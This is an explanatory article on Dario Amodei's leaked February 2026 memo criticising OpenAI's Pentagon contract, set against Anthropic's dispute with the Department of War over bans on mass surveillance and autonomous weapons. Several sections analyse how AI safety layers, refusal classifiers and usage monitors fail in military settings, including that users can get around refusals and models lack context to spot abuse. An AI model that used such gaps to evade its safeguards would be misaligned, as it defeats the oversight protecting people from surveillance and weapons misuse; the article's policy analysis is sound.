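# Dario Amodei's leaked memo on OpenAI and the Trump administration, and his apology (March 2026)

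## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon before the memo

On Friday, 27 February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote a memo of about 1,600 words to his staff. By then President Donald Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic's rival OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the US Department of Defense. Amodei attacked that agreement in the memo and explained why he thought the Trump administration disliked Anthropic. The technology news site The Information published the memo on 4 March, and Amodei apologized the next day. Much of the memo is hard to follow without knowing about the months of contract talks that preceded it.

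### The companies and the officials

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, makes Claude, a large language model. Such models learn patterns from large amounts of text and can then write, analyze documents and produce computer code. OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, makes the competing ChatGPT. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with other former OpenAI staff. DW's *Pentagon pressures Anthropic in escalating AI showdown* (2026) puts the number of founders at seven. Co-founder Jared Kaplan later stated that their purpose was "to put safety at the center as AI progress accelerates," in a declaration quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

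Pete Hegseth heads the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Emil Michael, his undersecretary for research and engineering, led the talks with Anthropic. Michael is a lawyer and former Uber executive, and *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026) describes him as effectively the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He took over the department's AI work in August 2025 and read through its existing contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he came to think the Biden-era officials who signed the first Anthropic deals had not been paying attention. But the $200 million agreement at the center of the dispute dates from July 2025, six months into Trump's second term.

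### The contract and the two red lines

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor. In March 2025 they gained access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that can handle Top Secret documents. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into work across the department.

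According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and nobody in the department identified a supply-chain risk before March 2026. The military also came to depend on Claude. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Claude was still one of the few models available for classified use in February 2026. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, traces the eventual break to officials' shock when they learned how much they relied on Claude.

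The usage policy for government agencies was looser than the one for ordinary customers. Agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The two red lines were the policy's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved.

Anthropic's restrictions on military use of Claude were written terms that it had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores. This is relevant to the memo because Amodei went on to criticize the technical safeguards in OpenAI's deal.

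In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but refused to give up the two red lines. From early December Amodei and Michael argued the point by email and traded draft contract language.

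Two incidents soured the talks, and the accounts of both conflict. In December Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei told him to check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed allowed missile defense. Michael later gave the court a milder version, in which the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to a red line. In January, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's part in the raid. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern, and the government does not dispute that Amodei told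 the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

### What each side argued

Michael told DefenseScoop that a company could not sell AI to the Pentagon and then stop the department from doing its work with it. The principle behind this is that the military answers to an elected president and to the law, while a supplier is not accountable to voters or soldiers. The practical argument is that an officer who has to act in seconds cannot stop to work out how a company in San Francisco would read its own usage policy. A senior Pentagon official told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception." Michael wanted the government to set the limits. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him saying that the department had regulated autonomy for years, including cases such as a drone swarm that reaches a base faster than people can react. He told CBS News that "at some level, you have to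 trust your military to do the right thing." Federal law already barred mass surveillance and internal policy already restricted autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon saw no need to write either limit into a contract.

Anthropic conceded much of this. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Two days later, Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*, reported Amodei's view that Congress should ultimately set the rules and that a private company could not go on deciding such questions for long. Amodei estimated that Anthropic accepted 98 to 99% of the military's uses.

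Amodei objected that the law allows too much surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One such record reveals little, and Amodei told CBS that this kind of surveillance "was just never useful before the era of AI." A powerful model can combine the scattered records into a full picture of each person's life across the whole population. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

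If Amodei is right about the law, a promise to follow it would not prevent the surveillance he feared. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal." But Amodei was worried about surveillance that the law permits, so both men could be telling the truth and still disagree about the contract. This seems to be the crux of the dispute and the point on which Anthropic's case is strongest.

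The red line on weapons had a different basis. Amodei thought current models were too unpredictable to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defense. He said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to improve the models. *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, calling the red lines "reasonable" and language models "not ready for prime time in national security settings." Shanahan had led Project Maven, the military program for analyzing drone footage that Google abandoned after its employees protested, so he was not a natural ally of companies that refuse defense work.

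The Pentagon had a better answer on autonomous weapons than on surveillance, because deciding whether a weapon works well enough to use is a normal part of the military's job. But the main restriction on these weapons was the department's own policy, which it can rewrite.

### The threat of a supply-chain risk designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government has not disputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses." The Pentagon publicly gave the deadline as 5:01 p.m. that day. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei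 pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats Claude as essential to it.

The secretary's power to make the designation comes from 10 U.S.C. 3252, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. Congress was worried that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. It defined supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a national security system, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into one, a category that covers systems for intelligence, the command of forces and weapons. The secretary may exclude a company that poses this risk from contracts for these systems, and may require other contractors to drop it as a subcontractor on them. The statute gives him no power over other agencies' purchases or a defense contractor's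 other business.

He must also consult procurement or other relevant officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available." He then has to tell the relevant committees of Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Anthropic calls this a duty to use the least restrictive means. The wording is a little softer than that, but it still raises the obvious question of why the Pentagon could not simply have stopped buying Claude.

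The label is usually applied to foreign companies. Pentagon instructions from 2012 describe the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, gives China's Huawei and Russia's Kaspersky as typical examples. The government had never applied the label to an American company.

When Hegseth issued the formal designation in early March, he also relied on a second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713. It has a similar test of whether less intrusive measures are available, and it ordinarily entitles the company to notice and 30 days to respond before the agency decides.

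### 26 and 27 February

On Thursday, 26 February, Parnell repeated the deadline on social media and wrote that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions." Anthropic had received new contract language overnight. Michael said the department had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic said the offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will." Amodei then published a refusal, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He added that Anthropic would help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it dropped Claude. Michael responded on X by calling Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" and accusing him of wanting to control the US military personally.

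OpenAI's position that day looked close to Anthropic's. Nolan, citing Axios, reports that Altman told employees in a Thursday memo that OpenAI would push for the same limits in its own talks about classified work. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On Friday Altman questioned the Pentagon's threats in a CNBC interview and said of Anthropic, "I mostly trust them as a company" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

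At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, 74 minutes before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the "Leftwing nut jobs at Anthropic" had tried to strong-arm the military. He directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period. Two sources told CBS News that US forces still used Claude in the attack on Iran, which began within hours of Trump's post.

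Hegseth followed with a post on X at 5:14 p.m., according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking a veto over military operations, and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the US military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic," effective immediately.

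Section 3252 does not support that last order. The statute covers a company's products inside national security systems, but Hegseth's order covered all of the company's dealings with anyone who also deals with the military. Taken literally, it would have barred a defense contractor from using Claude in a customer service chatbot, and thezvi argues that it would have pushed Anthropic off the major cloud services it runs on. Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited any legal authority, as the law firm Willkie noted in *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth had also not yet made the written finding that Congress requires, which he made on 3 March.

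The same evening, Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that a designation could legally affect only their use of Claude on Pentagon contracts, and promised to challenge any designation in court. The government's lawyer took a similar position on 24 March, telling the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the ban on commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

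Even the narrower, formal designation was a serious penalty. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by thezvi, warned that startups hoping to sell to the Pentagon would avoid Claude as a precaution. But on the night of 27 February, Hegseth's post, which ended with "This decision is final," was all Anthropic's staff and customers had to go by.

A few hours later, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the department's classified network. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) has a timestamp equivalent to 10:12 p.m. in Washington. Altman named two of his company's most important principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and wrote that the department "agrees with these principles." They concern the same issues as the two red lines over which the department had just broken with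 Anthropic.

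## What the memo said about OpenAI's contract and safeguards

Much of Amodei's memo replied to Altman's announcement. Altman had named two principles that the Pentagon supposedly accepted, and Amodei argued that OpenAI's contract could not enforce them. The contract let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, so the contract itself ruled out very little. OpenAI was therefore relying on a "safety layer" of refusals and classifiers. Amodei thought such layers mostly fail in military work, because a model lacks the information it would need to recognize abuse. TechRadar reported that he also called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious," but his technical argument does not depend on that charge.

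Amodei wrote the memo the day before OpenAI published part of its contract, so he must have been working mainly from Altman's announcement and his own months of talks with the Pentagon. OpenAI amended the contract on 2 March, two days before the memo leaked, so some of what he attacked had already changed when the public read the memo.

### A contract for all lawful purposes

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains two paragraphs of the contract. They first allow the Pentagon to use the AI system "for all lawful purposes," which Anthropic had refused to permit, and then set limits. Any handling of private information for intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and with other existing rules for intelligence agencies. The Pentagon may not use the system for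 "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities," or for domestic law enforcement except where the law already lets the military take part.

Almost all of these limits refer to laws and policies that already bind the Pentagon. If the government may legally buy Americans' location records and analyze them, an agency could do so with OpenAI's models and still comply with this text. The word "unconstrained" adds little, since an agency could call its monitoring constrained if it followed almost any internal rule. Before the amendment, thezvi wrote in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* that the language offered "almost no protections."

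OpenAI read its contract differently, writing that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract made explicit that this was not a lawful use. Neither of the two published paragraphs contains such a statement. The rest of the contract is secret and may contain stronger language, but the first step of Amodei's argument holds for the published text.

The wording also affects who interprets the limits. According to Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits defined by laws and policies, which the Pentagon interprets and applies first. Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University Law School who specializes in government procurement, warns that a contractor who disagrees can usually only start a dispute after the fact and may wait months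 or years for an answer. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi reports that Altman said both that it was not OpenAI's place to interpret the law and that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional uses even if the Pentagon considered them legal. thezvi could not reconcile the two statements.

A contract for all lawful purposes may also legally restrict what the safety layer can block. thezvi reports, but does not vouch for, a belief on both sides of the Anthropic talks that once a contract permits all lawful use, the company cannot legally build safeguards that refuse lawful requests. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety layer, which it calls a "safety stack."

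Tillipman asks which term would prevail if the safeguards blocked a lawful use, and thinks Hegseth gave the department's answer in his January AI strategy memo. He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," which Tillipman reads as covering both technical safeguards and contract terms. Altman did not claim a firm right either, and his account left even working safeguards dependent on the Pentagon's willingness to accept them. He told employees he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them." He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

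### "Maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater"

In the passage quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, Amodei conceded that safety layers "don't have zero efficacy" but wrote that, for military applications, they are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater." The Decoder's introduction applied the 80% figure to OpenAI's contract, though Amodei was describing "these kinds of approaches" in general.

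The 20% figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. Amodei introduced it as "our general sense," and it is unclear what it is a percentage of. It could mean the share of forbidden requests that the safeguards would stop, the share of the promised protection that a customer would really get, or simply "not much." Measuring it would require a large set of realistic military requests, each reliably labeled as permitted or forbidden, and a finished safety layer to run them through.

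OpenAI had not yet finished its safety layer. Connie LaRossa, who leads its US national security policy, said on 4 March that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated," and The Decoder mentions a three-month implementation period to settle questions including the technical mechanisms. Amodei's judgment is informed because his company builds such safeguards, but it had also just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. OpenAI also lacked evidence for its position, since it wrote of both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that "we are confident that this cannot happen" before it had settled how the safeguards would work.

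Amodei argued that a model lacks information about whether there is a human in the loop, whether the data it is analyzing comes from Americans or foreigners, and whether customers gave the data with consent or someone bought it "in sketchier ways." He added that refusals are generally unreliable because users can often get around them.

Suppose a Pentagon analyst gives a model a table of location records, each with a phone's identifier, a time and a position. The analyst asks which phones were within 200 meters of a certain street corner on Saturday afternoon, and where each one was that night.

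In one version, the Army issued the phones to soldiers, who agreed to location tracking. A tank of solvent leaked near the corner, and a medical officer needs to find everyone who breathed the fumes. In another version, the phones belong to city residents, a data broker sold the records, and people were protesting at that corner on Saturday. The answer is now a list of where the protesters live. The model gets the same columns and the same question both times. The cases differ in how the records were obtained and what the analyst intends to do with them, and the table includes neither. The software could ask the analyst to state a purpose, but it couldn't verify the answer.

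The same problem applies to weapons. A model that ranks ten vehicles in a drone image by how likely they are to be enemy launchers gives the same ranking whether an officer will check it or another program will fire on the top three.

Amodei's point is sound, but it has limits. Coordinates in Ohio make it very likely that the table includes Americans, so a cautious company could block every bulk location query about places in the United States. This would prevent the list of protesters, but it would also block the medical officer's work, and the Pentagon would have good grounds to complain because its contract covers all lawful purposes. A safeguard that blocks the abuse and still allows the legitimate work is harder to build, and it would need the missing facts.

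A classifier that reads only the same request and data has the same difficulty. It can do somewhat better with a long record of queries, since ten thousand questions about American street corners look different from a single question.

OpenAI promised to place engineers with security clearances alongside the government's users, with cleared safety researchers also "in the loop." This seems to be the best reply to Amodei, because an engineer can ask what a project is for and where the data came from, information the software lacks. Amodei's answer was that engineers can look at only a small share of the queries. That is surely true of a system with many users, but occasional checks may still deter an agency that would have to break the rules on a large scale to benefit.

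OpenAI went further and wrote that its setup would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed." This is hard to accept as stated, because a company that runs the model on its own terms in the cloud can see what goes in and what comes out, but not what the Pentagon does with the output. The New York Times explainer *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) answers "No" to whether technical guardrails can prevent mass surveillance. It says that today's guardrails do not always work as designed, and that AI systems could contribute to surveillance or autonomous weapons in many ways even when the guardrails work.

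OpenAI also claimed that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It wrote that other labs had reduced or removed their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. thezvi objected that Claude Gov had its own safety layer, with refusals, classifiers that could reject requests or flag them for later analysis, and engineers who could monitor queries. He did not know whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed these safeguards or the Pentagon merely allowed them. His description conflicts with the account in which Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything and Anthropic never saw its scores. If thezvi is right, OpenAI's safeguards resemble what Anthropic already had, and the main difference is that OpenAI says its contract guarantees them.

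Neither account refutes Amodei's view that the written prohibition had to be the main safeguard because the technology could not be. But a written prohibition is only as effective as the company's ability to detect breaches, and the two accounts disagree about how much Anthropic could see.

### Palantir's classifier

Anthropic had been serving government agencies through Palantir. Amodei was scathing about a classifier, or similar machine learning system, that he wrote Palantir had proposed and that would supposedly block certain uses. According to The Decoder's account of the memo, Palantir had offered it to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei wrote that Palantir took Anthropic's problem to be "you have some unhappy employees," and was selling something to placate them or to make "what is happening invisible to them." Elsewhere in the memo, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*,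 he credited Anthropic with holding its red lines instead of "colluding with them to produce 'safety theater' for the benefit of employees."

A person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans denied that the company is working with Palantir on defense, according to The Decoder. The denial does not contradict the claim, because Palantir could have pitched a classifier to OpenAI without selling it, or OpenAI could have built its own.

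The claim that Palantir made the offer rests on Amodei's word, and the motive is his interpretation of what Palantir's people were thinking. They may have described the product as reassuring to staff and also believed that it worked. The technical criticism is easier to assess. A classifier from Palantir would lack the same information as one from OpenAI, unless Palantir connected it to records of where each dataset came from. Palantir could conceivably do this, since its business is organizing government data, but the quoted passages don't describe the product in enough detail to tell.

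### "Analysis of bulk acquired data"

Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data." He told staff that the phrase "exactly matched this scenario we were most worried about" and that "we found that very suspicious." Anthropic refused to delete it.

Other evidence supports the core of this. thezvi published a similar account on 3 March, the day before the memo leaked. According to thezvi, Anthropic had become willing to let the Pentagon use Claude on material collected under FISA, as long as Claude did not have to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The Pentagon was ready to compromise on much of the rest but insisted on that analysis. thezvi drew on public and private sources and warned that the private ones might be mistaken or lying.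 Some of them may well have been at Anthropic, so the two accounts are not necessarily independent. But Michael wrote to Amodei about the bulk-collection wording on 4 March, so it is hard to believe that Amodei invented the disagreement.

The claim also matters for the Pentagon's public case that, on principle, no supplier may restrict lawful uses. If officials were willing to accept nearly all of Anthropic's terms in exchange for one phrase, they were bargaining over a particular use.

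Amodei's account of the Pentagon's request to remove the phrase about analyzing bulk data is well supported, but his account of the motive is an inference. He implied that the Pentagon planned to do what the phrase prohibited. A Pentagon lawyer could also have objected to the ban simply because it would interrupt existing work. Intelligence agencies already analyze commercial data, and a collection bought to follow a foreign network will usually contain some Americans. This more innocent explanation would not have reassured Amodei much, because some of that existing work is what he meant by mass surveillance.

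### The amendment of 2 March

OpenAI had negotiated its deal in about three days, from Wednesday to Friday. Altman later conceded that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy," a remark The Decoder quotes from the Financial Times. Employees had objected, and users were organizing a boycott. Tillipman attributes what followed to this backlash rather than to a formal legal review.

On Monday, 2 March, OpenAI announced two new clauses. The first provides that, "consistent with applicable laws," the Pentagon will not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals." The second states that "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of such people, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information." OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that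 its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but the two clauses OpenAI published do not include that affirmation.

The amendment addresses part of Amodei's criticism. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army quoted by thezvi, pointed out that intelligence agencies may currently use commercial databases to analyze Americans, so banning this goes beyond existing law. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, called the new language "a significant improvement."

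A ban in the contract may also strengthen the safety layer, because it gives OpenAI a much better claim to build safeguards that refuse the banned use. Thezvi thinks this gives OpenAI's own reading of the ban some practical force.

But lawyers questioned several of the words. Tillipman is concerned about "intentionally." The published text does not define domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that it had broken no rule if another task produced information about Americans as a by-product. Suppose an analyst asks about a foreign suspect's contacts, and the model returns profiles of two hundred people in Michigan whom the analyst did not set out to monitor. Tillipman writes that unless the contract addresses such foreseeable results, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition." Lawyers and employees who spoke to the Financial Times had the same worry about "deliberate."

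The head of AI researcher Jeremy Howard's law firm reached a similar conclusion in an informal opinion that Howard relayed. Courts tend to treat "intentionally" as a demanding standard, harder to prove than recklessness or negligence. The lawyer also thought that "consistent with applicable laws" tied the ban to laws that can change.

Carson welcomed the amendment but had a deeper objection. He imagined himself as an "evil" general counsel at the Pentagon looking for a way around it. The new clause mentions FISA, which defines "surveillance" roughly as intercepting communications with a device. So this lawyer would argue that running purchased location and browsing records through a model is analysis of data the government already owns, not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" would be harder to get around, but he would argue that both imply following somebody over time, so a single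 question, such as who visited a particular mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York, would be neither.

A decent reply is that the second clause expressly covers the use of commercially acquired information. Those words would have no effect if analyzing such information could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, and courts generally avoid reading contracts that way. This reply is stronger against the argument about "surveillance" than against the one about single questions, because a court could give the words some effect by applying them only to repeated searches for the same person.

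Carson's argument also suggests how the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's wording days after rejecting Anthropic's. OpenAI's clause names tracking, surveillance and monitoring, which leaves room to argue that a given analysis is none of these, whereas Anthropic's phrase named the analysis explicitly. This fits Amodei's view that the one phrase was the central issue.

There is another possible explanation. Bullock could not understand why the Pentagon would accept language so close to what it had punished Anthropic for requesting, and wondered whether officials had cared about the red lines at all or were lashing out at Anthropic's leaders. Outsiders can't settle this without the full text of both contracts, and Bullock thought readers' opinions of the clause would mostly depend on whether they already trusted OpenAI.

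Even a well-drafted ban needs a remedy for violations. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but Tillipman replies that termination comes after the forbidden use has taken place. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute must usually keep working and seek compensation later. OpenAI has not said whether its deal is an ordinary contract or an "other transaction" agreement, a more flexible type whose only dispute procedures are those the parties write into it. Termination also might not be possible in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

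### The policy on autonomous weapons

The amendment did not address weapons, as both Bullock and Howard's lawyer noted. OpenAI's stated red line is "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract is narrower. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct such weapons independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions, is similarly limited to decisions that already need human approval under the same rules.

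Amodei wrote that the requirement for a human in the loop when firing weapons was a Pentagon policy "set during the Biden admin," and that Hegseth could change it alone, "which is exactly what we are worried about." He therefore did not consider it "a real constraint."

OpenAI did not dispute that Hegseth could change the policy, but said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today," so its models would have to stay within the current standards even if the government loosened them. If OpenAI is right about the contract, Amodei's objection fails.

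The published text only partly supports OpenAI's claim to have fixed the current rules in place. It cites one weapons policy by date, Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence that requires the Pentagon to test that autonomous systems perform as intended before deploying them. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, which most naturally means whatever the policy is at the time. thezvi reports that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's claim. He could see a case for it on the directive, but he considered the directive a weak barrier. Tillipman left the question open because the full agreement is secret. Amodei was therefore right about the text OpenAI published, and OpenAI could prove him wrong only by publishing more of the agreement.

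OpenAI's second defense does not depend on any policy. The company will provide its models only through the cloud, from data centers, and not on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device and so could not use its technology.

The cloud restriction excludes one important case, a drone that loses contact with its base and goes on choosing targets with the model it carries. It does not exclude a weapon that receives its instructions over a network. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because any such use of a large model would run in the cloud anyway. The war with Iran partly illustrates this, as Tillipman cites the Washington Post's report that Claude was generating proposed targets there through Palantir's Maven system. Whether a person reviews each proposal before anyone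 fires depends on the military's procedures, not on where the model runs.

The Pentagon had offered Anthropic different wording on oversight. By Michael's account, the department would affirm that it kept "appropriate human oversight" and the ability to override or disable the AI system, "as appropriate." Anthropic's lawyers saw the last two words as a loophole, since the Pentagon could decide that an override was not appropriate in some situations. As thezvi acknowledges, there can be good reasons to decide this, because an enemy might find a way to use the override. thezvi reports that the Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of the phrase by the end, and thinks the two sides had probably found acceptable language on weapons. If so, the remaining obstacle to a deal was the analysis of Americans' data.

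## What the memo said about Sam Altman and OpenAI's staff

Amodei's memo went beyond the contract to criticize Altman, whom he had known for almost ten years, and OpenAI's staff. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "an example of who they really are," and described many of Altman's comments as "straight up lies" and "gaslighting." Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal*, which excerpts a TechCrunch story, adds that he accused Altman of posing as a "peacemaker and dealmaker" and OpenAI of caring mainly about "placating employees." He also called those employees gullible.

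Some of these charges are about Altman's words, which anyone can compare with his actions, but the charges about motives were Amodei's guesses about a rival he already distrusted.

### "Straight up lies"

A lie is a statement the speaker knows is false. Misleading someone with a true statement is not lying, nor is saying something sincerely and later changing one's mind. Reporters quoted the phrase "straight up lies" without saying which statements it referred to, so the fairest way to test the accusation is to examine the main things Altman said on 26 and 27 February.

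On the evening of Thursday, 26 February, Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff that the company had "long believed" AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and called these "our main red lines." According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, he also told them he wanted a contract for classified work that would allow any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments." He warned that this might not "look good" in the short term. A source told Axios the same day that OpenAI wanted to keep its models in the cloud and have researchers with security clearances follow their use. The Pentagon deal Altman announced on Friday night included both ideas and was roughly what he had told his staff he would seek, though it looks like a reversal.

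An older change of position is easier to show, because Goldman notes that OpenAI removed explicit bans on military and warfare uses from its policies in 2024. This makes "long believed" seem slightly exaggerated, although a company can accept military work in general and still object to these two uses.

Altman's Thursday message was misleading in a different way. He gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of uses that were unlawful or unsuited to the cloud. The natural reading is that he considered domestic surveillance off limits because it was illegal, whereas Amodei's red line was meant to stop surveillance that is legal. The two companies were using the same words for different limits, and an OpenAI employee who read about "our main red lines" could easily have concluded that Altman fully backed Anthropic's position.

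thezvi argued that Altman did not seem to understand how the red lines differed. If so, he was mistaken and not lying. It is a charitable reading, since Axios reported that the Pentagon was already insisting that OpenAI accept "all lawful purposes," the wording Anthropic had rejected. But Altman was negotiating in a great hurry, and people in a hurry do miss things.

Altman's announcement on Friday that the Pentagon "agrees with these principles" was probably true. Pentagon officials had said all along that they did not want to conduct mass surveillance, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes that "human responsibility for the use of force" closely follows a policy the department had held for years. The department could therefore agree to both principles without giving anything up. But Altman posted this a few hours after Hegseth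 had punished Anthropic over the same two subjects, so it sounded as if Altman had won a concession. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Altman said he had received guarantees, and that observers doubted them because Hegseth had refused to give Anthropic the same ones.

"Misleading" therefore fits Altman's statements better than "false." OpenAI came closer to a false statement when it wrote that its contract explicitly excluded mass domestic surveillance. The two paragraphs it published contain no explicit exclusion, but OpenAI wrote this on Saturday, after Amodei's memo. Amodei may have known of other false statements from his own dealings with the Pentagon. The negotiations were confidential, as thezvi notes, so outsiders can't rule this out.

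### The "pattern of behavior"

Amodei connected the February statements to Altman's past conduct, writing that "these facts suggest a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman." A Wall Street Journal feature, which To Vima republished, quotes the passage. The feature draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, and a couple of its stories help explain what Amodei meant.

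In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI on the condition that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of its co-founders, would not be in charge, and Altman promised this. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if he did a bad job, which Amodei felt conflicted with the promise. Later, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman denied having said it.

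The first story resembles Amodei's 2026 complaint that Altman assured his staff he shared Anthropic's limits while offering the Pentagon terms it could accept. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, reports that Sutskever also criticized Altman, in a memo that listed a "consistent pattern" in his conduct, with "Lying" as the first item.

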